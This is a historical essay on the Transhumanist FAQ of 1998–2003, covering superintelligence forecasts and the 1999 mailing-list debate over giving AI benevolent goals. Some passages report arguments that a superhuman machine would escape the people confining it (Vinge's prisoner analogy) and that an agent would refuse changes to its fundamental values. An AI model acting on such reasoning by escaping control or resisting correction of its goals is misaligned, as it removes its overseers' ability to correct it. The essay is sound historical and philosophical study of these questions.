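# Superintelligence and Existential Risk in the Transhumanist FAQ, 1998–2003

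## What the Transhumanist FAQ was and how it was written

The Transhumanist FAQ is a collection of questions and answers about transhumanism, a movement whose members want people to be able to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, organised the drafting on public mailing lists in July and August 1998 and released the first version in February 1999. He published a thorough revision in October 2003, after moving to Oxford. Much of the text is about life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), overpopulation and religion. A smaller part is about whether new technologies could cause human extinction, whether superintelligent machines would threaten people, and whether to ban the research.

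### The movement behind it

In the revised FAQ, Bostrom (2003) gave a formal definition of transhumanism in two parts. The first defines it as a movement holding that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, especially by developing technologies that end ageing and enhance human capacities, and by making them widely available. The second also defines it as a field of study, which includes the "potential dangers" of those technologies. The definition included danger from the start. In Bostrom's draft of the general questions (1998), posted on 14 July, the possible results of superhuman AI and molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things to atomic precision) range from lifelong happiness and the abolition of disease to the extinction of intelligent life.

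The main meeting place for people with such views was the extropians list, an email forum of the Extropy Institute. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the institute in 1992 and named it after "extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The institute's transhumanism was originally libertarian. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom recalled that the quality of postings on the movement's lists varied a good deal, but that the best discussions were well ahead of anything in print on the implications of future technologies.

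Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 as an umbrella for transhumanists of all political views. They also wanted the movement to be more academically respectable and free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in its earlier gatherings. The association had two founding documents, a short Transhumanist Declaration and the FAQ. The FAQ had to introduce outsiders to some very strange ideas while representing people who disagreed about politics and much else, which helps explain its tone.

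The 2003 version defines a posthuman as a possible future being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it no longer clearly counts as human. In the 1998 draft, Bostrom had called such a being a "higher" life-form, in the sense in which a human is higher than an ape. He later dropped that phrase but kept a comparison with other primates when describing the intellectual heights that many transhumanists hope to reach. He also warned readers not to assume that a world with posthumans would have no humans. Under his definition, a posthuman could be a heavily augmented person, an enhanced upload, or a completely synthetic artificial intelligence. The FAQ therefore discusses hostile AIs and hostile enhanced humans under the same question.

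Uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Bostrom described a procedure in which technicians would first scan a brain in fine detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into microscopes. They would then reconstruct its network of neurons, combine this with computational models of each type of neuron, and run the result on a powerful computer. A slower method would replace neurons one at a time. Bostrom reported a widely accepted view that a person survives if their memories, values and dispositions carry over and their earlier stages help cause the later ones. He thought uploading could meet both conditions, though the existence of several copies would be a problem for any theory of personal identity. Some consequences of uploading affect safety. He reckoned that an upload running on a computer a thousand times more powerful than a brain would think a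 thousand times faster, and that uploads could copy themselves so quickly that resources would soon run short unless somebody regulated their reproduction.

### From a call for questions to a published text

The Transhumanist FAQ began as a public relations project. On 5 July 1998, in a thread about the image of transhumanism, Bostrom's *Let's do an FAQ!* (1998) proposed finding the movement's weak points and strengthening them. He asked anyone who had presented transhumanist ideas to outsiders to send him the five questions or objections they heard most often. He would sort and count these, and members of the mailing list would then work out good answers. Questions chosen this way reflect outsiders' concerns, which are not necessarily the ones informed people would rank highest.

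The Extropy Institute already had an FAQ, and More (1998) replied that it was due for a review. Bostrom (1998) told the list that he had something more general in mind. He suggested that parts of it could go into the extropian FAQ, perhaps with changes to the answers on politics and economics.

Within a week he had 28 questions, which he posted on 11 July in *Let's work on the FAQ!* (1998). He wanted two types of answer to each. The "full answer", of perhaps two paragraphs, would form the basis of the FAQ. The one-liner, for use in debates and interviews, was to be funny, disarming or hard to counter. Two of the 28 items concerned danger. One was the question of how superintelligent machines would treat humans. The other was an assertion, evidently left in an outsider's words: "These new technologies will be used in war and may cause our extinction."

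Greg Burch, a list member, suggested grouping the questions by theme, and Bostrom (1998) agreed. From then on he posted them one section at a time. At the suggestion of another contributor, Michael Nielsen, he added questions about dangers and about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. On 16 July he posted the question "Might transhuman technologies be dangerous?" without an answer. Bostrom (1998) explained in his covering note that he was too tired to think of an answer, and asked whether anybody had rhetorical ideas.

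On 21 July William John (1998), who ran a website called Futurist Think Tank, compiled the questions from both lists, with replies that were mostly his own. On war, he wrote that people would need to monitor and direct the development of nanotechnology to prevent malevolent uses. He expected superintelligent machines to behave as rationally and ethically as their makers, which assumes both that the makers are ethical and that the machines will resemble them.

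Bostrom's draft on society and politics (1998), posted on 25 July, was more careful about machines. He wrote that their behaviour was difficult to predict, but hoped they would be tolerant, since their human builders would influence their values. He again left the question about war and extinction blank. Under the heading about whether technology will solve all problems, however, he wrote that human survival might depend on international agreements to prevent hostile military uses of new technology, or to delay them until defences existed.

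Kathryn Aegis (1998), an American feminist and disability rights activist, supplied a draft answer the same day. She thought this section particularly important because it dealt with people's fears, and she recommended a personable style with little jargon. She pointed to a long historical trend from brute force towards cooperation, and to the internet, which began as a military project and became a tool for research and conversation. Her answer was reassuring, but it covered only half of the question and did not address whether the technologies might cause extinction.

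On 27 July Bostrom (1998) told John that the final version should take no more than "a month or so". On 14 August Bostrom sent the list the last section of questions, on practical matters. In the same message (1998), he invited experienced transhumanists to help write up the FAQ and promised a draft on the web, where anyone could suggest changes through CritLink, a tool for commenting on web pages. Writing up the FAQ then took him about six months.

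Bostrom announced that the FAQ was finished on 20 February 1999. *The FAQ is completed!* (1999) puts its length at more than 15,000 words and the number of contributors at 50 or more. Bostrom singled out Aegis, for painstaking editing, and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden who had written some of the answers. He observed that many of the questions "are really objections", and said transhumanists should respond vigorously to those that rested on misunderstandings. Where critics had found a genuine problem, transhumanists should admit it, build it into their own thinking and be grateful. This is a good rule, and an uncommon one in a document written to win people over. His reason was still partly tactical, since each point conceded would leave one fewer weak point in later encounters.

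The feedback Bostrom invited included a dispute over AI in February and March 1999. By the end of August, tactical reasons for discussing the risks no longer satisfied him. On 31 August, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young list member who wrote about AI, complained that a fairly large share of his fellow subscribers were naive technophiles. He meant people who expected nanotechnology to bring them a luxury car and who answered any mention of its military uses by repeating the words "active shields" as though they were a magic cure (Yudkowsky, 1999). Sandberg proposed publishing more studies of the pros and cons so that outsiders would not get that impression. Bostrom (1999) replied that this was the wrong reason. He argued that the risks should be studied because they were real, and that people who thought only about spreading the message were not serious about anticipating and averting threats, which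 "ought to be one half of transhumanism".

Bostrom suggested thinking of transhumanism as support for certain options that technology would offer, such as longer life, rather than for technology as such. Someone who holds that view can consistently worry about malicious nanomachines. He proposed first separating real threats, such as destructive nanotechnology and malicious AI, from the small or imaginary ones that troubled the public, such as cloning and genetically modified food, and then discussing strategies against the real ones. In effect, this reversed the method of July 1998, when the public's objections had set the agenda. Bostrom thought that the Foresight Institute, which studied the prospects and hazards of nanotechnology, had managed this in its own field, and that transhumanists had "some way to go" to do the same for technology in general. He wrote that six months after releasing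 the FAQ, so he can hardly have thought that the first version had achieved it.

### The 2003 version and its questions about danger

Version 2.1, signed in Oxford in October 2003, credits nearly a hundred contributors over the document's life. Yudkowsky, listed first among those who helped with the revision, helped edit the entire text and commented on specific points of substance. By then he was a fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Bostrom cited his work on benevolent AI in the answer about superintelligent machines.

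The answer to "What if it doesn't work?", near the end of the FAQ, gives an idea of how far the outlook had shifted. In August 1998, Bostrom wrote that the world would presumably return to the status quo, which would be disappointing but bearable. The 2003 answer keeps the reassurance but adds that there are ways to fail completely, through what he now called an existential disaster, and that reducing such risks is a top priority.

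Four of the 36 questions in the 2003 version carry most of the argument about danger.

| Question in the 2003 version | Forerunners in July 1998 |
|---|---|
| 3.3 "Aren't these future technologies very risky? Could they even cause our extinction?" | The assertion about war and extinction (11 July), which became a question on 25 July; "Might transhuman technologies be dangerous?" (16 July) |
| 3.4 "If these technologies are so dangerous, should they be banned?" | No direct one; the remarks on international agreements in the answer about technology solving all problems (25 July) come nearest |
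| 3.7, on whether transhumanists have an ethical standard for deciding what counts as an improvement in the human condition | None in the drafts |
| 3.9, on whether unaugmented people will face "a threat" from posthumans or from superintelligent machines | "How will superintelligent machines treat us humans?" (11 July), widened on 25 July to take in posthumans |

Question 3.7 is relevant here because Bostrom used the answer to count the deaths that a delay in life-extending technology would cause, and advised supporters of bans to consider the figure. The wording of other questions also changed. In 1998, extinction came up as a possible result of war. It later became a question about the technologies themselves, covering accidents as well as attacks. The question of how machines would "treat" people became one about whether they would be a threat.

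It is unclear how widely other transhumanists shared the views in these answers. Bostrom described the FAQ as an attempt at a broad consensus on "responsible transhumanism", and in 2005 as a consensus or near-consensus document. He also took responsibility for all remaining errors, as an author does. When he wrote in 2003 that transhumanists "recognize a moral duty" to support efforts against existential risks, he was probably recommending that attitude at least as much as reporting it. Yudkowsky's 1999 complaint is evidence that many on the list had not held it four years earlier, though he was an unsympathetic witness.

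### Later versions, a namesake and a missing text

The 2003 text is the version that lasted. Bostrom reprinted it in an academic collection as *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ* (2014), and Humanity+, as the World Transhumanist Association later renamed itself, keeps a version 3.0 online with the same questions about dangers. On the same site, Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?* gives a different history from Bostrom's. It lists him last of six people who inspired the original, after Alexander Chislenko, More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and James Hughes, and it dates the association's adoption of the FAQ to 2001, whereas Bostrom called the FAQ a founding document. The two dates may be compatible, since the association adopted a new constitution in 2001 and could have formally adopted the FAQ then. The messages of 1998 and 1999 favour Bostrom's account of the authorship, since they show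 that he issued the call, sorted the questions, posted the sections and announced the result. They also show that other people wrote parts of it, as he acknowledged.

The Extropy Institute's FAQ is a separate work from Bostrom's, but the two are easy to confuse because the institute's came to have the same title. The surviving edition of the institute's *TRANSHUMANIST FAQ* cites material from 2003, so it is no older than Bostrom's revision. It covers the philosophy of extropy, describes the institute's principles and history at length, and includes a question about the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

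No full copy of the 1999 version has turned up, nor has any early translation. On 30 April 2001 the website KurzweilAI.net posted a page titled *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2001), promising the complete text "soon" and directing readers elsewhere in the meantime. The wording of the first version is therefore known only from drafts and mailing-list messages, which survive in at least two archives with some damage. For instance, the archived copy of Bostrom's draft of 25 July breaks off just before its last word, and the sentence about human survival can be completed only because a subscriber signing himself JF (1998) quoted the passage in a reply.

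The gap makes it hard to trace how the answers developed. Bostrom said that he added a lot of new material in 2003 and substantially reworked many old sections, so the later text doesn't show what the earlier one said. A passage that appears in 2003 but not in the drafts could date from any point in those five years, unless a list message quotes it or it refers to something datable. Part of the answer about bans replies to an article that the software designer Bill Joy published in *Wired* in 2000, so at least that part cannot have been in the first version.

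## What the FAQ meant by superintelligence and why it expected it

The answer on superintelligence is easier to trace than most of the FAQ because almost all of Bostrom's draft survives in a message he posted on 4 August 1998. The definition barely changed between that draft and the 2003 version, but the case for expecting superintelligence became much more quantitative.

### The definition

In the draft, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", and gave general wisdom, scientific creativity and social skills as examples. He left open whether it would be conscious and how it would be built, listing a classical AI program, a neural network, a set of linked computers and a human brain with extra circuitry as possibilities. Bostrom (2003) cut both remarks and redefined a superintelligence as an intellect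 with "the capacity to radically outperform" the best human brains. The new wording also covers a machine that could outdo people but doesn't, though nothing suggests he intended this.

Both versions of the FAQ define superintelligence strictly enough to exclude a machine that beats everyone only at chess, or even only at mathematics. Bostrom's earlier *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) was stricter still, requiring superiority "in every way", presumably including art and literature. Large organisations do not qualify either. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the source of most of the FAQ's reasoning on this subject, excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation with anyone.

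Both versions ask how people can make it more likely that superintelligence will benefit them than harm them. The 1998 draft calls this "the big question" and the 2003 revision calls it "the paramount question." In the revision, Bostrom also added ethicists to the long list of experts who would have to help answer it. He became more guarded about what transhumanists wanted for themselves. The draft says they tend to want to become superintelligences, while the revision says many of them would like to and calls the goal long-term and uncertain.

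### A faster mind and a better one

Weak superintelligence is a human mind run at higher speed, such as an upload on a fast computer. Strong superintelligence would also be qualitatively smarter. Bostrom illustrated the difference with a dog's brain, which would never become equivalent to a human's however much it was sped up. Similarly, there may be kinds of cleverness that human brains could not reach through speed alone. He suggested in 2003 that larger or more densely connected networks of neurons might produce some of these, while others might need a new cognitive architecture.

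The distinction and the dog example both come from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, introduced the terms weak and strong "superhumanity" while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. This argument required only speed, but Vinge thought that the world after superintelligence would depend on the strong kind, about which he could say much less.

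Bostrom doubted that the line between the two was sharp, but he gave no reason in the draft. He gave one on 14 September 1998, when a list member asked whether a superintelligence could achieve anything that ordinary people couldn't achieve given enough time. Bostrom answered that if the superintelligence is computable, people could in principle simulate it step by step and so do everything it does. The 2003 version has a tidier form of this argument, in which a very long-lived human who never makes mistakes and has enough scrap paper could compute anything a computer can.

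This is correct, but a person working at one instruction a second would need about three billion years to work through one second of a machine that performs 10¹⁷ instructions a second, the FAQ's higher estimate for a single human brain. The person could also do this without understanding any of the result. Bostrom accepted the practical point in the same message. He wrote that a gifted child from ancient Rome, brought up today, could learn to do what modern people do, but no amount of education would bring a modern person level with a superintelligence. He concluded that "qualitatively superior" might still be the least misleading description.

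### The hardware argument

Superintelligence needs hardware and software, and Bostrom began with the hardware, which he could quantify. The draft relies on Moore's law. He stated it as a doubling of processor speed about every eighteen months and said it had held for all computers, back to mechanical calculators. If it continued for a few decades, machines would match the brain, though he did not say how much computing a brain does. The 2003 version more carefully describes the law, which began in 1965 as an observation by Gordon Moore of Intel about the number of components on a chip, and adds two estimates of the brain's computing power.

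For the higher estimate, Bostrom multiplied four round numbers. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Each neuron fires about 10² times a second and has about 10³ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal. He assumed that a computer would need about ten instructions to represent the effect of one signal crossing one synapse.

10¹¹ × 10³ × 10² × 10 = 10¹⁷ instructions a second

In the 1998 paper, Bostrom had reached much the same total by assuming five times as many synapses and half as much work per signal. The agreement is weak evidence for the total, since the factors are rough and the two he changed nearly cancel. He also wrote in the paper that the true value could not be much higher, but the FAQ allows that it could be if important processing goes on inside the branches of individual neurons.

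The lower estimate comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He started with the retina, which detects edges and motion, something engineers already knew how to do. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina handles about ten images a second, each of a million points, and that robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to 10⁹ instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put it at 10¹⁴ instructions a second in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998).

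Moravec's method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing for its size as the retina does. Bostrom thought this was safe, and might even overestimate the brain's computing, because evolution had probably optimised a simple task like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought. The figure also assumes very efficient software, which is a more serious difficulty. It allows about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, compared with a million in the higher estimate, so programmers would have to replace whole groups of neurons with something simpler that does the same work. Bostrom conceded that they might learn how to do this only after they had built a human-level AI.

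The argument's main strength is that exponential growth turns large errors about the brain into modest errors about the date. A thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power amounts to only ten doublings, or fifteen years. Much larger errors would weaken the forecast. Vinge described a workshop in 1992 at which some participants put the best computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that single neurons were so capable that the shortfall might be as much as ten orders of magnitude. Closing that larger gap would take half a century of uninterrupted doubling, and Vinge thought hardware progress might well stall first.

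The fastest computer under construction in 2003 was IBM's Blue Gene/L, which was due to reach about 2 × 10¹⁴ instructions a second in 2005, twice Moravec's figure. The higher figure was 500 times greater than Blue Gene/L's speed. Reaching it would take about nine more doublings, or between thirteen and fourteen years, which gives a date of 2018 or 2019. Bostrom did not state this date and wrote only that human-equivalent hardware would quite likely exist "within not much more than a couple of decades".

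### Three routes to the software

Bostrom admitted that it was harder to predict when the software problem would be solved. One route was to learn from neuroscience how the brain is organised and which rules it learns by, and then run the same rules on a computer. Such a mind would have to learn from experience, as an infant does, rather than being completely specified by programmers. A second route was to combine methods from classical AI with genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate programs, keep the best and vary them. The result might not resemble a human brain. The third was to upload a particular person and then speed up and enhance the copy. The 1998 draft does not list uploading as a way of solving the software problem.

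Bostrom's 1998 paper relies mainly on neuroscience as the route to superintelligence. That route could be impractical if the brain depended on a vast amount of inborn wiring, with a separate and hopelessly complicated design for each ability. Bostrom gathered evidence that it doesn't. When researchers redirected visual signals into the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species, and human intelligence evolved too quickly for evolution to have encoded much detailed content in it. Bostrom thought that two or three learning rules might account for most of what the brain does. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to copy the basic principles in about fifteen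 years, by 2012.

Bostrom was much less hopeful about backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks. It works backwards from the errors in a network's output and adjusts each connection to reduce them. He wrote that it worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and that it needed detailed corrections that the real world seldom provides.

The paper also answers people who pointed to AI's record of broken promises. In the seventies and eighties, researchers had machines that ran about a million instructions a second, which Bostrom compared to an insect's brain. Human-level AI was impossible on such hardware, so its failure to appear was no evidence against the project. That argument is sound, but Bostrom also said that once the hardware arrived, "the cause of AI's past failure" would be gone. This doesn't follow, because although weak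 hardware was enough to guarantee failure, other things may have been missing too.

### The last invention and the intelligence explosion

According to the draft, creating superintelligence "is the last invention that humans will ever need to make", because superintelligences could do all further research better than people. The 2003 version changed "is" to "may be". The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is in the FAQ's reference list. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

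Good's claim about the last invention held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Neither version of the FAQ repeats this condition in its sentence about the last invention, although the next paragraph takes up the question of benefit and harm. Bostrom later answered that question with a call for benevolent goals. Vinge quoted Good's passage in full and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

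The intelligence explosion is missing from the draft. Bostrom listed the question "What is the singularity?" without an answer in a companion message the same day. In the 2003 version, he described the singularity as a hypothetical moment when technological progress becomes so fast that the world changes almost beyond recognition within months, days or even hours. He named the creation of a rapidly self-improving intelligence as the most likely cause. In this scenario, AI, large computer networks, closer integration of people with computers or another form of enhancement first produces something smarter than people. That system designs a smarter one, more quickly than its human designers could have, and the process repeats. Bostrom attributed the scenario to Vinge and reported that transhumanists disagreed widely about its probability.

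Bostrom's own papers give more detailed reasons for expecting a short step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom (2000) calculated in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that, if computer speeds doubled every two years, machines would think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of reaching human level, even without any clever redesign. AIs could also copy skills directly from one another, while every human has to learn from the beginning.

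He was cautious, however, about the feedback loop. In the same article, he wrote that the easy improvements might come first, after which each further gain would be harder to find, and that he saw no clear way to predict which effect would be stronger. The FAQ omits this question, which is crucial to the argument. If each generation of machines is twice as capable as the last and the next design problem is no harder, the first generation might need a year to solve it, the second six months and the third three months, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. If each problem is twice as hard as the one before, every generation takes a year, and progress is exponential but not explosive. If the problems get harder faster than that, progress slows down. All three outcomes are compatible with smart machines being able to design smarter ones.

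Later writers have debated this point. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, gave Good's reasoning its best-known philosophical treatment. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast it as a question about the returns on using intelligence to make more intelligence. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) rejects the hypothesis, arguing that it needs implausible assumptions about growth that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has adequately supported.

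People often claimed that nobody can know anything about what comes after the singularity. Bostrom objected that unpredictability is "logically distinct from abruptness of development" and needs its own argument. A sudden change can still have foreseeable results, as when a dam bursts above a town. The FAQ's advice depends on this distinction, because planning for superintelligence would be pointless if its effects were unknowable.

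Participants on the extropians list had discussed this in September 1998. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few more years of progress, and it would lead to advances "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object to that phrase. He was satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and pressed him on timing, which he thought was now the central issue.

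### The forecasts and the record

Bostrom knew that technological forecasts were unreliable. In the 2003 version, he noted that the moon landing came sooner than most people expected, while fusion power had still not arrived after half a century. He cited Wilbur Wright, who thought in 1901 that the secrets of flight were a thousand years away, but added that one could make an equally long list of promised breakthroughs that never came. Bostrom preferred to look at physical limits and trends. On that basis, he reported that many transhumanists expected superintelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century, and many of them in its first third.

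| Forecast by | Made in | Event | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine (more probable than not) | By 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Bostrom | 1997 | Superintelligence (probability above 50%) | By about 2037 | Open |
| Bostrom | 1997–98 | Supercomputer at 10¹⁴ operations a second | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
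| Bostrom | 1997–98 | Supercomputer at 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Bostrom | 1997–98 | Neuroscientists know enough to copy the brain's basic principles | About 2012 | Not yet |
| Bostrom | 2000 | Supercomputer at 10¹⁷ | Before 2019 | 2018 |
| Bostrom | 2003 | Supercomputer at 10¹⁷, worked out from the FAQ's figures | 2018–19 | 2018 |

The FAQ's hardware forecasts were very accurate. Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by October 2005. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) lists China's Sunway TaihuLight, which dates from 2016, at 9.3 × 10¹⁶, just short of the FAQ's higher estimate for a brain, 10¹⁷. The American machine Summit exceeded that estimate in June 2018, with about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. By June 2026 the record was 2.2 × 10¹⁸, or 22 times the estimate, which the supercomputer ranking TOP500 (2026) credited to LineShine in Shenzhen. The record speed doubled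 about every seventeen months from 2005 to 2018 and has since doubled every two years or slightly less. These rankings count high-precision arithmetic operations, which are not quite the FAQ's "instructions", but a two- or threefold difference would move the dates by only a couple of years.

The figure the machines reached was an estimate, though, and nobody knows whether it was right. In a 2005 postscript to his 1998 paper, Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at the level of detail planned by the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to model brain tissue, would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. LineShine runs at about a ninth of that speed.

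Even a correct estimate of the brain's computing power would give only the computing needed to run a mind once somebody has the program, not the computing or the years needed to find that program. Summit reached the estimated speed in June 2018 without producing human-level AI. Vinge had guessed that developing the software would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The hardware argument did establish that, from about 2018, lack of raw speed was no longer a good reason to think human-level AI impossible.

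Of the routes to the software, the first came closest to what happened. Today's leading systems are large artificial neural networks that acquire their abilities through training, much as the FAQ described, but their builders used backpropagation, the method Bostrom had thought would not scale, rather than learning rules discovered in the brain. In 2012, the year he had tentatively given for the neuroscience, a network trained with backpropagation won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the modern boom. His worry about detailed corrections had a simple answer for language, because a network learning to predict the next word of a text can check its prediction against the word that actually follows. Good had done better on this point in 1965, when he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", although he too thought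 its designers would first have to understand more about the brain or human thought. Genetic algorithms have played a minor part, and nobody has uploaded a human being.

By December 2026 these systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also did a growing share of the research on their successors, which is the beginning of the loop Good described, though people still take part. No publicly known system outperforms the best humans in practically every field, so none meets the FAQ's definition. Bostrom was somewhat less confident by March 2008, when he added a note to his 1998 paper explaining that he had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by 2033 and put the actual probability below 50%. With 2033 now seven years away, that estimate looks less cautious than it did in 2008.

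## How the FAQ came to ask for AI with benevolent goals

How machines smarter than people would treat humans depends on the machines' goals. In July 1998, Bostrom hoped that such machines would be tolerant. By October 2003, he was asking their builders to make friendliness to humans the machines' highest goal. Much of the reasoning came out in February and March 1999, in a dispute on the extropians list that began within a day of the FAQ's release.

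### From hope to a moral code

William John had offered a one-line reassurance that the machines would be as ethical as their makers. Bostrom (1998) gave more of an argument in his draft of 25 July. Humans live peacefully with their dogs and cats, he wrote, so he saw no obvious reason why humans and machines could not coexist happily. He added in brackets that the way people treat animals raised for food suggested "a much less appealing analogy".

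He could have made more use of the two comparisons by combining them. A pig is by most accounts about as clever as a dog, and neither can overpower its owner. The pig fares worse because its owner wants something different from it. By the same reasoning, what happens to people living alongside superintelligent machines would depend mainly on the machines' goals.

Bostrom also pointed out that posthumans would find plenty of room on other planets and in other solar systems. An arrangement acceptable to everyone is therefore possible, but the stronger side might not choose it, and Bostrom then asked whether people could bring it about. He thought they could, since the machines' builders would influence even "what moral codes they will regard as inviolable", but he did not explain how they would do so.

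Bostrom (1998) made more progress in a December exchange with Yudkowsky. He argued that a superintelligence could work out its makers' moral system, even if they had never spelled it out, and could see how they meant it to apply to particular cases. The makers would have to define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and on people's gradual development into posthumans, and give the machine a strong desire to live by it.

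Yudkowsky thought this was exactly the wrong answer. He asked what would happen if the designers made a mistake, such as giving the machine too rigid a definition of "human". It might then keep people alive for trillions of years but forbid them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom. Bostrom admitted that a mistake might destroy humanity, but he thought Yudkowsky's scenario unlikely. He suggested safeguards, such as a clause that would let humans or their descendants democratically overrule the machine's other laws. When Yudkowsky compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert, Bostrom proposed climbing into the driver's seat while the truck was still moving slowly.

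Yudkowsky also thought it would be immoral to make sure the machines were kind to humans. Bostrom replied that people wanted to survive, and that nobody could reasonably ask them to engineer their own martyrdom. He added that sparing humans would be sensible even for someone who doubted that human life had great moral value, in case it did.

In the surviving sentence from the 1999 version's answer, which is about machines that people program, Bostrom proposed making tolerance and respect for human well-being "core elements of the programming, making part of an inviolable moral code".

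### The charge of mind control

Yudkowsky asked Bostrom to add a warning to that sentence, saying that some people thought such a code would be "a hideous mistake" from a programming point of view and that some questioned whether it was moral. He counted himself and another list member, Billy Brown, among the critics, and thought Moravec might be one too. Bostrom suggested posting the comment through CritLink and corrected him about Moravec. In his new book *Robot*, Moravec had called for laws requiring manufacturers to build robots "securely nice in the first place", and had written that designers could make them enjoy serving people. Yudkowsky replied that goals nobody had designed could and would arise in such machines, and that this had probably not occurred to Moravec.

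On 23 February, Brown (1999) made two objections, which he considered fatal, to programming a posthuman to obey a fixed moral code. He argued that a posthuman would be fully sentient, so this would be mind control, just as it would be if done to a child or another adult. The code would also fail in the long run, because a society of superintelligent beings who could modify themselves would not stay bound by it. Brown wanted the FAQ to recommend only that the first such beings understand and respect existing human moral codes.

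Bostrom thought that Brown had confused two cases. A person who already exists has rights, so others may change that person's mind only by means such as persuasion. When people choose what kind of mind to create, no one yet exists whose rights they could violate. Parents make this kind of choice when they choose a partner and bring up a child, and they have a duty to teach the child good values. Bostrom wrote that a child with a posthuman's power and no such upbringing would be like a super-clever, egomaniac toddler with nuclear weapons. He assumed that the new being's makers would choose only values that it would be happy to have and that would give it a life worth living.

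Brown answered with another case, in which religious parents fit their young child with a neural implant. The implant makes the child believe fervently in their faith, keep all its rules and never be able to change this belief. Brown saw no difference between that and programming a sentient AI. But the two cases differ because the child exists before the operation, and so has rights of the kind Bostrom had described.

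The case is also disturbing because the child can never reconsider. Bostrom said the next day that he did not want this for an AI, which could think about morality and even be able to change its fundamental values. He conceded that the phrase about an inviolable code perhaps suggested coercion, when he meant only choosing human-friendly values over indifferent or hostile ones. Brown thought the word "inviolable" had caused the confusion.

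Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, thought control would be straightforward. In a passage that Brown quoted, Lorrey cited experiments in which electrical impulses to the brain made people scratch themselves or move in other ways. The subjects felt that they had decided to move and gave good reasons for it. A machine controlled this way might never resent it, but that hardly answers Brown's moral objection, which was to just this sort of hidden control.

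Even without coercion, it may still be wrong to design a person to enjoy serving others, however content that person is. Bostrom's assumption about a life worth living does not settle this question. He did not discuss it in the 2003 version either, although he wrote there that posthuman persons could have at least the same moral status as present humans. Such persons could include a synthetic AI built to put friendliness to humans above everything else.

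A subscriber who signed as den Otter (1999) had no moral objection to giving an AI basic rules, since people raise children in much the same way, but he had practical doubts. He thought that creating separate superintelligences was a big mistake and that people should upload themselves and become the first ones. Uploading would avoid the difficulty of writing values into a machine, but a human with superhuman power is not obviously safe. In 2003, Bostrom placed the same obligations on people who planned to become superintelligent as on people who planned to build a superintelligence.

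### Whether a machine would keep its goals

Bostrom answered Brown's practical objection by arguing that a being with a fundamental value does not want to change it, and so will not look for a way round it. An agent judges all its options by what it wants now, including the option of changing its own goals. Suppose it wants people to flourish and predicts that some change to its programming would make it indifferent to them. It can then predict that people would do worse after the change, so the change is bad by its present standards. For the same reason, it would try to give friendly values to any successors it created.

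Bostrom used two imaginary robots on a computer screen to explain what he meant by a fundamental value. The simpler one, RatioBot, has a list of possible states of its world, with a number for the value of each. It simulates every sequence of ten moves open to it and carries out the one that leads to the state with the highest value. RatioBotII can also look further ahead and set itself subgoals. It can drop a subgoal whenever it finds a better one, but it always uses the list to decide which is better, so only the values on the list are fundamental.

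Real machines could not work this way. A screen of ten by ten squares, each either black or white, already has about 10³⁰ possible states. Nobody could write such a list for the real world, so the makers of a real machine would have to express its values in a much shorter form, and they could not check in advance how the machine would apply them to every new situation.

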